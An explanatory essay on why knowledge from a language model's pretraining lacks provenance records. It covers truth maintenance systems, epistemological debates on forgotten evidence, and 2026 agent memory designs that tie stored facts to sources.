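# Pretrained knowledge in AI agents that must record where their beliefs came from

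## What provenance is for, and why pretrained knowledge lacks it

Provenance is the record of where a belief came from and of the steps that led to it. The word was first used in archives and the art trade, where it means the chain of owners behind an object. Computer scientists later applied it to data, and in 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published a standard vocabulary for recording how a piece of data came about, who revised it and when it stopped being valid. AI agents now need such records too. In these programs, a large language model plans, searches, calls other software and keeps notes from one task to the next. Some agent designs accept a belief only if it comes with a record of the observation or document behind it. But the language model also brings a great deal of knowledge from its training, with no record of where that knowledge came from.

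An agent may believe that the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, was built for the 1962 World's Fair. It may have read this on a web page today, or a user may have mentioned it in conversation. Or it may have read and heard nothing on the subject, and its language model simply produces "1962" when the question comes up. The claim is true in all three cases, but the agent can't record the same information about where it came from. It can record an address, a passage and a time for the web page, and a name and a time for the user. It so far has nothing to record for a date that came from the model's weights.

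Requiring a record of where a belief came from goes further than the old rule that beliefs need evidence. *Beliefs Require Observations*, a short wiki entry (Nesov, 2009), states that rule as "you really do have to observe it". Pretrained knowledge can satisfy the rule. For example, somebody attended a fair, somebody wrote about it, and the model was trained on the text. The model's knowledge of the fair comes from an observation, but the model has no record connecting the two.

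### Three jobs of a provenance record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six purposes of provenance records in agents: verification, attribution, debugging, safety enforcement, audit and recovery. Several of these concern an agent's whole run. For a single belief, the six purposes reduce to checking the belief, deciding how much weight to give it, and withdrawing it when its source fails.

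Checking is the simplest use of provenance. A person who has the page's address can open the page and see whether it gives 1962, though the page itself may be wrong.

Weighing means deciding how much trust the belief deserves. A city archive counts for more than an anonymous forum post, and two sources count for more than one if they are independent. Suppose an agent starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and judges that a page is four times more likely to state the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Two independent pages bring the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the second page merely copied the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. An agent without provenance cannot tell these two cases apart, and copying is the norm on the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents an openly released family of language models, reports starting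 from 38.7 billion filtered web documents and removing 67% of them as exact copies of others.

Some provenance records also deserve less trust than others. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the agent's software logs as it runs, links that a person or a model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares about itself. They rank declared links weakest, and these include citations that a model writes into its own answer.

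Withdrawal matters when a source fails. If the page's editor finds that the date was a guess, the agent has to find the belief that rested on the page and any conclusions drawn from it, such as that the tower's sixtieth anniversary fell in 2022. Truth maintenance systems, programs that store the reasons for every belief, exist for this purpose. *PACMI* (2026) applies a similar idea to agent memory, where news that a hotel has no rooms left invalidates the memories that depended on a stay there. Withdrawal removes the page's support for a claim without denying the claim, which would still stand if a user had independently told the agent the same thing.

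### How training turns documents into weights

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Pretraining sets these numbers. Developers collect text, clean it, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed it to the model in batches. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A quantity called the loss measures the model's error, and it is high where the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change with each weight. It moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch.

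For the plainest version of the method, stochastic gradient descent, the derivation by Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, gives this update:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ηₜ / b) · Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), with the sum running over every example z in the batch Bₜ

Here wₜ is the list of weights before step t, b is the number of examples in the batch, ℓ(wₜ, z) is the loss on example z, ∇ marks its gradient, and ηₜ is the step size.

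The batch might include a page about the Space Needle, a recipe, a court ruling and some computer code, each with its own gradient. In the phrase "for the 1962 World's Fair" on the Space Needle page, the model gives the right date a modest probability, and the page's gradient points towards weights that would give it a higher one. The program averages all the gradients and uses only the average to update the weights. The next batch then changes the same weights again.

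The scale of pretraining makes the mixing thorough. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5.5 trillion tokens, using 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, at each step. That makes roughly 650,000 steps and about 170 tokens of text for every weight. The weights can't hold a full copy of the text, and the training procedure doesn't produce a catalogue of it.

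The formula loses the source in three ways. It leaves out the page's address, author and date unless they appear in the text. Summing loses more, because many different batches could have produced the same total. The program also computes each gradient at the current weights wₜ, which depend on every earlier batch, so the same page would have changed the weights differently if it had come a month sooner. How much that page contributes to the model's knowledge therefore depends on what came before it in training as well as on the page itself.

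The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that if every batch held a single example, one could attribute each change in the weights to that example, but modern batches run to hundreds of thousands or even millions. Garima and colleagues accept that there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect on the loss among its members, so they use an approximation. For each step that used a training example z, they credit z with (ηₜ / b) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) for its effect on a test question z′, then add up these credits. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) restates it, the product of the two gradients is positive when training on one example reduces the loss on the other.

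That calculation needs the training data and either a replay of the run or copies of the weights saved along the way. The source may therefore still be recoverable, even though the weights don't record it. Ettinger and colleagues released the data and intermediate weights of Olmo 3, so anyone with enough computing power can go back to them. Such releases are unusual. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail* that the major developers keep the origins of their training data secret, and that a model's parameters do not by default link back to that data. An agent built on a closed model therefore has no link to the sources of its pretrained knowledge and no access to the data and saved weights needed to find them.

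### What the weights do keep

Some traces of the training history survive. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, and inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. At each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the invented facts. It jumped after each encounter, then fell as training moved on to other text. Knowledge accumulated when encounters were frequent enough to add more than the model forgot between them. Even the jump was spread over many steps, because practical training methods carry part of each gradient into later updates.

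To see how repetition affects the weight a model gives a claim, it helps to compare two groups of passages in this experiment. The model was trained on some passages as ten identical copies and on others as ten paraphrases. The copies produced larger jumps in probability and faster forgetting, and by the end of the run the two groups had gained about equally. But neither ten copies nor ten paraphrases of an invented claim are evidence for it. The probability rose because the model was trained on the text repeatedly, and it would have risen in much the same way for a true claim reported by ten independent witnesses.

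Observations of ordinary pretraining are consistent with this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus and a model's chance of recalling it correctly, though *LMEnt* (2025) finds that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and which it forgets. Developers also partly choose the frequency. After removing duplicates, the Olmo team deliberately showed the model its highest-rated web text up to seven times. A model's confidence that the Space Needle dates from 1962 therefore reflects something like the number of times it saw the claim, and an agent that treats this as the number of independent sources will count the same sources many times over. The agent can make the same mistake when it finds a web page that agrees with its pretrained knowledge. If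 that page, or one it copied, was in the training data, the agreement adds little evidence.

The weights also hold a faint trace of when the model was trained on a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six sets of facts in succession, then examined its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question. A simple classifier could tell facts in the first set from facts in the last with about 90% accuracy. After thirty more passes over all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment used a model that had already been pretrained, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to pretraining itself. The trace also reflects only when the model was last trained on a fact, not which document the fact came from.

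### Pretrained and contextual knowledge

Pretrained knowledge, also called parametric knowledge in the literature, is what a model can state from its weights alone. Contextual knowledge is what it takes from text in the prompt, and reading that text doesn't change the weights. A page the agent read today and a remark the user made are both contextual. They are easy to source because the software around the model put the text in the prompt and can log where it came from.

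Often both kinds are present at once, as when the page gives 1962 and the model would have answered 1962 without it. To settle such cases, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replace the date in the retrieved passages with a false one, say 1974, and ask again. If the model now answers 1974, they count the answer as contextual; if it still answers 1962, they count it as parametric. If it gives both dates or neither, the basic procedure leaves the case undecided. Usefully, the test relies on the model's behaviour and doesn't require guessing what goes on inside it.

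An agent that keeps notes can easily blur the boundary between pretrained and contextual knowledge. Suppose the model answers 1962 from its weights and the agent saves the answer to a file. Next week the software places the file in the prompt. The claim is now contextual, with an address and a date, and it looks like something the agent once read. Designs such as *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) try to preserve the boundary by keeping facts tied to a source apart from inferred experience. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), knowledge in weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, and most deployed agents therefore favour stores people can inspect.

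### Supporting and contributing sources

A second distinction is between supporting and contributing sources. A supporting source is a document that agrees with a claim, whether or not it helped produce the claim. A contributing source is a document or store of knowledge that caused the model to make the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) called these "corroborative" and "contributive". It drew the distinction because one group of researchers was using "attribution" to mean finding texts that support an output, while another was using it to mean finding training examples that had influenced the output.

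A guidebook published after the model finished training can support the claim about the Space Needle, but it cannot have contributed to the model's weights. But a training document that never mentions the tower may have contributed, perhaps by supplying the date of the Seattle fair. Worledge and colleagues warn that methods for tracing influence turn up training texts with no relevant content. They argue that fields such as law need both kinds of source, one to show that a document is correct and the other to show what it borrowed from.

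Checking, withdrawing and weighing a belief require different information about its sources. Checking needs only a supporting source, so any good history of the fair will do. Withdrawal needs the contributing source, because an agent has no reason to drop a belief when a page it never relied on is discredited. Weighing needs enough of the causal history to tell whether two supporting sources share an origin. An independent history is good evidence about the Space Needle however the agent came by its belief, so Abbas and colleagues seem to go too far when they hold that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. Their complaint does apply when a model writes its answer first and then picks a passage that matches, because picking the passage that way guarantees the agreement.

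Contribution is also less clear-cut than the definition suggests. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that knowledge in the weights can mask the effect of a document in the prompt. If the page about the Space Needle is deleted, the model may still answer 1962, as if the page had no effect, but if the page is changed to say 1974, the model may answer 1974. Both results can occur with the same model and question, and then no single source can be identified as the one that produced the answer.

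### Beliefs, and the difficulty stated

The word "belief" needs some care when applied to a model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for a belief-like state inside a model. It should be accurate where one would expect the model to be right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. Each condition is a matter of degree, and they leave open whether any model meets them. Provenance requires only a thinner sense of belief, in which an agent believes that the Space Needle dates from 1962 if it has the claim in its store or will reliably assert it when asked, and acts accordingly.

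Even in that thin sense, pretrained knowledge conflicts with a rule that an agent may hold a belief only together with a record of the observation or document it came from. When the model produces the date of the Space Needle from its weights, the prompt contains no source document and the weights contain no pointer to one, so the agent has nothing true to enter in the required field. A design that keeps the rule must exclude the belief, find a source for it, or label it as something other than a sourced belief.

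Excluding pretrained knowledge is hard because the agent also needs it to read the page, for example to understand what a World's Fair is or to notice that a date of 1692 must be a misprint. The agent can easily find a document that supports a pretrained belief, but it would be false to record that document as the belief's origin. The documents that contributed to the belief are in a training corpus that the agent's owner may never see. A label such as "from pretraining" is true, but it doesn't let a reader check the source, tell how many independent sources the belief rests on, or know what event should lead to its withdrawal.

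## A program that stores the reasons for every belief: truth maintenance systems

Programs that store a reason for every belief are much older than language models. Jon Doyle designed one for his 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published it the next year. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes it as an independent module that manages the beliefs of a larger problem-solving program. The larger program passes each conclusion to the module, along with the beliefs it used to reach it, and the module then works out which beliefs still have support. Doyle called it a truth maintenance system, but it cannot check whether a belief is true, and Doyle (1983) preferred "reason maintenance system" as a less deceptive name.

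### Doyle's system step by step

The system keeps a node for each belief. A node is "in" if the program currently holds the belief and "out" if it doesn't. Being out means only that the belief lacks support; the opposite claim needs its own node. A node's status depends on its justifications. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) writes each justification as a triple (I, O, c), where c is the belief it supports, I (the inlist) contains the beliefs that must be in, and O (the outlist) contains the beliefs that must be out. If both conditions hold, the justification is valid and c is in.

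Suppose an agent reads on a tourism page that the Space Needle dates from 1962. Four nodes are enough to follow what happens:

- p: the tourism page gives 1962
- e: the tourism page is in error
- n: the Space Needle dates from 1962
- a: the tower's sixtieth anniversary fell in 2022

The agent's problem solver supplies three justifications: ({}, {}, p), ({p}, {e}, n) and ({n}, {}, a). The first has two empty lists, so it is always valid, and Doyle calls a belief with such a justification a premise. The second lets the agent believe the date as long as it has no reason to think the page is wrong. Doyle calls n an assumption because it depends on another node being out. Nothing supports e, so e is out, and the other three nodes are in.

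When the page's editor admits that the date was a guess, the problem solver adds the justification ({}, {}, e). Node e is now in, so the justification for n is no longer valid. The system looks for another valid justification for n, finds none and marks n out. Node a, the anniversary, depended only on n, so it goes out too. Node p stays in because the page did give 1962. Both n and a would have stayed in if n had another valid justification.

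Circular reasoning could keep a belief in after its evidence has failed. Suppose the problem solver had also inferred the date from the anniversary, with the justification ({a}, {}, n). After the page failed, n and a would support each other, and nothing else would support either. Doyle's definition rules this out by requiring an argument for every node that is in, meaning a finite sequence of steps that each use only beliefs established by earlier steps. An agent that saves its own answer and later reads the note as evidence creates the same kind of circle. The check can catch it only if the note's justification records that the agent wrote the note itself.

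The system also handles contradictions once the problem solver identifies them. Suppose the agent finds a photograph of the finished tower with the date 1960, and accepts the date unless the caption is wrong. The problem solver marks the two dates as contradictory. The system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, selects one to retract, and does so by adding a justification for something on that assumption's outlist. If it selects n, it adds a justification for e, the claim that the page is in error. It never retracts a premise this way, so a contradiction that rests entirely on premises and ordinary inferences from them remains.

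### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time, so the agent can't easily compare what follows if the page is right with what follows if the photograph is right. To switch between them, it has to introduce a contradiction, which it cannot later take back. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) removed this limit. De Kleer had been writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, and when its predictions conflict with a measurement, it has to compare several components that could be faulty.

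In de Kleer's system an assumption is simply a decision to take something for granted, such as the accuracy of a page. A set of assumptions is an environment. A belief n holds in an environment E if n follows from E together with the stored justifications J, written E, J ⊢ n. An environment from which a contradiction follows is a "nogood". Each belief carries a label, which is a set of environments with four properties:

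- It is consistent: it contains no nogoods.
- It is sound: the belief follows from every environment in it.
- It is complete: every consistent environment that yields the belief includes one of those in the label.
- It is minimal: no environment in it includes another.

The label therefore lists the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough for the belief. A small example can be worked by hand. Let P, G, E and U be the assumptions that a tourism page, a guidebook, an encyclopedia and a user are accurate. The page and the guidebook both state x, that the Space Needle opened for Seattle's World's Fair. The page and the encyclopedia both state y, that the fair took place in 1962. Their labels are:

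x: {{P}, {G}}
y: {{P}, {E}}

The first route to n, the date of the tower, is to infer it from x and y together. The system takes one environment from each label in every possible way and forms the unions, which gives {P}, {P, E}, {G, P} and {G, E}. The second and third of these both include {P}, so they are redundant and the system drops them. The second route is the user's own statement that the tower dates from 1962, which adds {U}. The label is now:

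n: {{P}, {G, E}, {U}}

Then the agent notices that the guidebook and the encyclopedia give different heights for the tower, so they can't both be accurate. The system records {G, E} as a nogood and removes it from every label:

n: {{P}, {U}}

The agent can still believe the date from the page alone or the user alone. If the user retracts, {U} becomes a nogood and only {P} remains. If the page also fails, the label is empty and n is out. The order of these events doesn't affect the result. The disagreement about height removed one way to derive the date, even though the guidebook and the encyclopedia may both be right about the fair, because G and E each covered a whole work. Separate assumptions for each statement would have prevented this, but would have required many more assumptions.

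With k assumptions there are 2ᵏ possible environments. De Kleer considered his system practical with 1,000 assumptions because it rarely has to construct more than a tiny fraction of the possible environments, but DeCoste (1991) found that labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex.

Withdrawal also needs planning, because deleting a stored justification directly may require the system to restore contradictions it had simplified away and then recompute many labels. De Kleer therefore recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that the agent may later want to retract. To retract it, the problem solver declares that assumption contradictory. An agent's designer therefore has to decide, when a belief enters the store, what can later be withdrawn separately.

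### Entering a language model's answer

This example illustrates how Doyle's and de Kleer's systems would treat a language model, though neither researcher was writing about one. Suppose the agent queries its model for the date of the Space Needle, with no information about it in the prompt, and the model outputs 1962.

The simplest option is to enter the model's answer as a premise. In de Kleer's system its label is then {{}}, which contains only the empty environment, so the belief holds whatever else the agent assumes. (An empty label, {}, would mean that the belief has no support.) If a page contradicts the answer by giving 1963 under the assumption P, the contradiction depends only on P, and {P} becomes a nogood. The agent must then reject the page and every belief that has no other support. The result is worse if the model gives two incompatible answers on different days and both are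 entered as premises. De Kleer's system would treat this as an error to report to the user, and Doyle's would leave the contradiction in place.

A better approach is to record every answer from the model as depending on a single assumption W, "the weights are right". The table shows three beliefs before and after the agent withdraws W. The page from the earlier example also supports the first belief.

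| Belief | Label with W | Label without W |
|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle dates from 1962 | {{P}, {W}} | {{P}} |
| The Eiffel Tower dates from 1889 | {{W}} | {} |
| The Eiffel Tower is older than the Space Needle | {{W}} | {} |

To withdraw W, the problem solver declares {W} a nogood. This immediately removes every belief that rests on the weights alone and every conclusion that needs one of those beliefs. The date of the Space Needle remains because the page also supports it.

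This is simple but much too blunt. If the model gets the date of a single bridge wrong, and the agent holds the right date as a premise, the ordinary treatment of contradictions makes {W} a nogood, and the agent also loses its beliefs about the Eiffel Tower that depend on W. If the right date comes from a source that the agent accepts under an assumption Q, the nogood is {W, Q}. The agent can then rely on either its model or that source, but it can't draw conclusions that need both.

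The designer could instead give each answer its own assumption. After an error, the agent would then lose only one belief and whatever depended on it. But this assumes the answers fail independently, and two wrong answers may come from the same bad page in the training data. Grouping the answers by source would solve the problem, but the weights don't contain the information needed to do it. De Kleer warned that deciding which assumptions to create can be hard for a problem solver or its designer. When beliefs come from a person's notes or a sensor's readings, the sources at least suggest how to group them.

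The agent also uses its model to read the tourism page, so strictly the date it takes from the page depends on W too, and the date's label should be {{P, W}}. If all such labels included W, withdrawing W would leave the agent with the text of the pages it had logged but no beliefs about what they mean. A designer can reasonably leave W out of the labels of beliefs the agent reads from a page, because anyone can compare the agent's reading with the page, whereas an answer that came from the weights alone has no page to compare it with.

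### Harman's case against keeping reasons

Doyle's system gives up a belief when its last justification fails, and philosophers call a theory with this rule a foundations theory. Under a coherence theory, an agent may keep any belief that fits with its other beliefs, whatever the belief's origin. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986), and Feldman (1989) sets out the argument in a review of the book. People generally can't remember their justifications, and Harman held that they shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need. A foundations theory would therefore require them to abandon most of what they believe, which is implausible. On Harman's view, a person should give up a belief only when he or she positively believes that the reasons for it are no good.

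Harman's psychological evidence came from debriefing experiments. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported two in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. Test-takers had to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told each test-taker that she had done well or badly, but they had chosen the verdict at random beforehand. They later explained this to her in full, then asked her about her performance and ability. In the second experiment, observers watched both the feedback and the debriefing.

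Ross and colleagues report that the original impressions largely survived. Both the women who took the test and the observers kept judging ability in line with feedback they now knew was meaningless. But in one version, the experimenters also discussed how first impressions tend to outlast the evidence for them, and this generally removed the women's mistaken beliefs about themselves.

Harman concluded that people don't record which beliefs depend on which others, so they fail to notice when new information undermines an old belief. The success of the fuller debriefing fits this reading, since the women could evidently correct themselves once someone pointed out the link between the false score and their opinion of themselves. A truth maintenance system would have stored that link from the start.

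But a belief may also survive because the person has gained a new reason to hold it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave each participant two invented case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. They asked some participants to write an explanation of the link, and later told them that the cases were fictitious. The beliefs persisted, and the results suggested that thinking up an explanation helped to sustain them. In Doyle's terms, the explanation looks like a second justification, but it should count as one only if the person would have accepted it without the cases. If the only reason to think that boldness helps firefighters is that the bold ones in the case studies did well, the argument is circular.

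The experiments show how people revise their beliefs, but Harman needed a conclusion about how they should. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the ordinary judgement that it is irrational to keep a belief in these circumstances, and offers another explanation of the participants' behaviour. In *Harman's hardness arguments*, Millgram (1991) objects to the book's repeated inference that because one method of revising beliefs is too hard, its rival must be the rational one. The clutter argument has this form, and it is even weaker when applied to a computer, which can easily store an address beside each belief.

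Feldman's own objection is that Harman overlooked the possibility that a present justification can replace a forgotten one. Feldman could not remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians, and that nobody had corrected him lately when he mentioned the governor. These facts justified his belief. By contrast, someone who believes that next Sunday will be sunny, with no forecast in mind and no record of being right about such things, has an unjustified belief, which Harman's theory would let that person keep.

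### Gärdenfors and Doyle on the cost of reasons

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors brought the dispute into computer science. In *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992; first published in 1990), he distinguished three kinds of change: adding a belief, revising beliefs to accommodate a conflicting one, and giving up a belief because its reasons have turned out to be invalid, as when a measuring instrument malfunctions. He held that an agent could make these changes without storing reasons, using only an ordering of its beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment" to determine which to give up first. He called it "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and added that justifications are seldom withdrawn.

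His example shows how an ordering can represent a reason. An agent believes r, that it is raining, and h, that Oscar is wearing his hat, and also that if it rains Oscar wears his hat. Now it has to give up r. Since r is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "r or h" and "r or not h", the agent must give up one of these. If it keeps "r or h", it can combine this with the rule about rain to infer h. If it keeps "r or not h", it must give up h too. The relative entrenchment of the two statements encodes whether rain was the agent's only reason for believing that Oscar is wearing his hat.

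Gärdenfors had not calculated how much computation was involved, so Doyle did so in a 1992 reply. With justifications that have empty outlists, updating the beliefs takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Revision by a fixed entrenchment ordering can take time exponential in the number of stored beliefs. For the ordering to capture the agent's reasons, the agent must also update it whenever it draws a new inference, and Doyle argued that this should take about as much computation as updating the reasons themselves.

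Doyle also found that the best available way to define reasons from an ordering of beliefs fails when a belief has two reasons. Under that definition, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. Suppose a page and a user both support the date of the Space Needle. Giving up either one leaves the date in place, so neither counts as a reason for it. This is a serious defect for an agent that may have to withdraw sources, because the agent needs to know how many supports remain.

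As for psychology, Doyle thought a useful program didn't need to reason as people do, and that people might prefer one that reasoned better. He also showed how to reproduce Harman's conservatism inside a system that stores reasons. For any belief α, the system adds the justification ({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α), which keeps α in until something directly challenges it. This would be a more tentative way to admit a language model's answers than entering them as premises. But every answer would get the same justification, which doesn't record where the answer came from. If someone discredits a document in the training data without mentioning the Space Needle, the system registers no challenge to the date.

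Doyle left open whether either approach could fully represent the other. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved the two mathematically equivalent. The choice between them is therefore largely practical, and Doyle's approach is better suited to agents that read documents. A new document gives the agent a reason for particular beliefs, and withdrawing the document removes that reason. Re-ranking everything the agent believes after each such event would be a less direct way to store the same information.

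### When the evidence is forgotten

Pretrained knowledge raises the question of whether a belief can be justified when its holder no longer has the grounds for it. Better bookkeeping can't settle this, because the record of those grounds never existed. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999) used the question against internalism, the view that only what is in a person's own mind can justify a belief. In his example, Sally reads in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Most people would say her belief is still justified, even though she can no longer produce the evidence.

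Under Goldman's own theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Sally's belief is justified because she got it from a good newspaper and retained it through normal memory, even though she can't say so. Goldman then changes the story so that Sally read the claim in a disreputable tabloid and forgot where she had read it. Her present state of mind is the same in both versions, but on his view her belief is now unjustified because it came from the tabloid.

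Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, answer that Sally does have present evidence. She seems to remember the fact clearly, and she has reason to trust her memory on such matters. Feldman had already given Harman this reply, using the example of Governor Cuomo. Feldman and Conee accept that her evidence is equally good in the tabloid case, so her belief is justified there too, but they deny that it is knowledge, since she would be right by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes a more permissive position, that merely holding a belief gives it some justification. On that view, every answer a language model gives with any consistency would have some justification, including the false ones.

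Like Sally, a language model can end up with the same answer whether it came from the newspaper or the tabloid. But Sally presumably had some idea of how far to trust the paper when she read the article, whereas a training step adjusts the model's weights to predict the text whether or not the text is reliable. A reliabilist would therefore want to know which texts about the Space Needle the model was trained on and how well training preserved their content, and the agent can't find out. An internalist would want the agent to have evidence now of how often this model is right about the dates of buildings, which the agent could have if somebody tested the model. Until then, an agent that believes "1962" because the model produced it is in much the same position as the person who expects sunshine on Sunday.

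## Agent memories that tie each stored fact to a source

Doyle's and de Kleer's systems accepted whatever justifications the problem solver gave them. In today's agents, a language model often supplies both the belief and its justification. It reads a conversation, writes short notes for later use, and names the passages each note came from. Agents need such notes because a prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. Three memory systems from 2026 require a source for every note. None can record pretrained knowledge as a source, although *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, counts pretraining as an implicit source of much of what an agent knows.

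### Writing a fact into memory

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory that keeps the raw conversation and treats everything else as an index to it. Its evidence records hold each remark word for word, with the speaker, time and session. The system never rewrites these records, though a user can have them deleted. Fixed rules pick out details from the evidence, called signals, such as dates, names, sums of money and web addresses. A language model derives short facts from the evidence, called beliefs, each linked back to it.

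Eywa saves a new remark and finds its signals before it calls a language model. The model then proposes candidate facts, and a validator V accepts a candidate f only if it passes four tests:

V(f) = support(f) ∧ hard(f) ∧ subject(f) ∧ act(f)

The support test requires f to share enough wording with the source passage, allowing for near matches. The hard-value test requires any date, sum, quotation or similar detail in f to match a signal. The subject test requires the subject of f to appear in the passage or among Eywa's known entities. The last test checks that f preserves any negation or uncertainty.

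In an audit of 143 samples, the validator rejected 11 of 132 candidates, mostly because they shared too little wording with the source or contained an invented value. But about two-thirds of the audited candidates contained no hard value to check, and only 59 of the 2,541 stored facts in the database behind Joshi's main benchmark run contained one. For the other facts, the validator relies heavily on shared wording, which can't distinguish "Ana lent Tim money" from "Tim lent Ana money".

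Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, start from a related problem. An agent that stores everything as plain text may treat a quotation, a search keyword and its own inference alike. Their system, MemIR, divides memory into typed units that they call atoms. Pages hold stretches of dialogue, and spans hold exact passages from it. Names, times and short labels for events serve as search cues. Claims state facts, and no other atom counts as factual. For every cue or claim x, MemIR requires

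∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of all spans and sup(x) is the set of spans that x cites. In words, each claim must cite at least one passage, and every passage it cites must exist.

A language model writes the claims, and Jin and colleagues describe no equivalent of Eywa's validator. A claim that the Space Needle dates from 1962 could satisfy the constraint by citing a remark about the weather. The prompt for writing claims forbids invented details, but the model may not comply. The same prompt tells the model to avoid words such as "said" and write the underlying fact, so a user's statement that the Space Needle dates from 1962 should become simply "The Space Needle dates from 1962." Only the attached span then shows that a user said it, which is an odd choice for a system meant to keep track of sources. Losing the user's doubts as well would be worse. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026)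 reports that two memory products turned a tentative false claim into a confident fact in every trial, while verbatim storage never did.

The third system, the subject of *Agent Zero Memory*, has three stores: a timeline of events, a graph that links people and projects to those events, and a "documentary memory" of lasting facts about the user. The paper defines a provenanced item as a pair (x, π(x)), where x is the item and

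π(x) = ⟨o(x), t(x), ev(x)⟩

Here t(x) is a fixed creation time, and ev(x) is a pointer that leads, perhaps through intermediate summaries, to a raw source such as a file or a remark. The origin o(x) must be one of five tags: SCAN, INFER, DOC, DIALOGUE or MANUAL. An item that came only from the model's weights fits none of these tags well. INFER is the closest, but even an inferred item needs a pointer to a raw source.

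A background process cleans and indexes the sources, uses a language model to extract events, and builds the graph. The paper gives two accounts of the documentary memory. In one, a deterministic procedure copies it from the user's own notes, so it can't contain inventions. In the other, a language model extracts it. Each entry also has a one-line abstract and an overview, which a mechanical procedure probably couldn't write. If a model writes them, it can add things that aren't in the user's notes.

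### Drawing on memory to answer

Eywa retrieves facts without calling a language model. Fixed rules classify the question and set the weights for several searches, including searches by meaning, keyword, date and entity. The system then combines the rankings:

score(f) = Σ w_c / (k + rank_c(f)), with the sum running over the searches c

Here w_c is the weight of search c, rank_c(f) is the position of fact f in that search's results, and k is 20. With weights of 1, a fact that comes first in one search and fifth in another scores 1/21 + 1/25, or about 0.088. A fact that comes first in one search and is absent from the others scores about 0.048. If the question is about a particular person, the system multiplies the scores of facts about anyone else by 0.05.

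The best facts go into the answering model's prompt, with separate instructions on how freely it may reason. In strict mode, it may use only direct evidence. Balanced mode also allows clear implications but no outside knowledge. Advanced mode allows "ordinary common-knowledge bridges" where the retrieved facts specifically support them.

MemIR searches spans and cues as well as claims. If a search finds a span or cue, such as a name or a quotation, MemIR replaces it with the claims linked to it, or discards it if it has none. It then groups each claim with its evidence, and a language model selects the most useful groups. In one case, the search found both a plan to meet at 3 pm and a later change to 4 pm. The model marked the later claim as direct evidence and kept the earlier one only as background.

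Jin and colleagues instruct the answering model to report insufficient evidence when the selected claims don't answer the question. One category of their BEAM-100K benchmark tests this with questions the system should decline. MemIR scored highest in that category, with 37.5 out of 100, and the next best system scored 25, so an instruction to stay within the evidence evidently often fails.

### The citation lock

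Agent Zero first uses a classifier to decide whether the user's message needs memory. If it does, the system searches all three stores at once. In each search, a language model chooses filters, opens items and writes a partial answer with citations. The system then merges the partial answers.

*Agent Zero Memory* calls an answer citation-locked if the model opened every item it cites and each separate claim has support from at least one of those items. If the model can't meet both conditions, it must decline to answer. According to the paper, this leaves fabrication "structurally excluded rather than merely discouraged".

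The software does enforce C ⊆ O, because it gives the model no way to cite an item it hasn't opened, and this rules out made-up references. But checking whether an item supports a claim requires interpreting both, and the paper describes no component that does this. Suppose the model opens a note that the user visited the Space Needle on Sunday. It then answers that the user spent Sunday at the Space Needle, built for the 1962 World's Fair, and cites the note. The 1962 date came from the model's weights, so the definition excludes this answer, but the interface allows it. The claim about fabrication therefore holds only for the citations.

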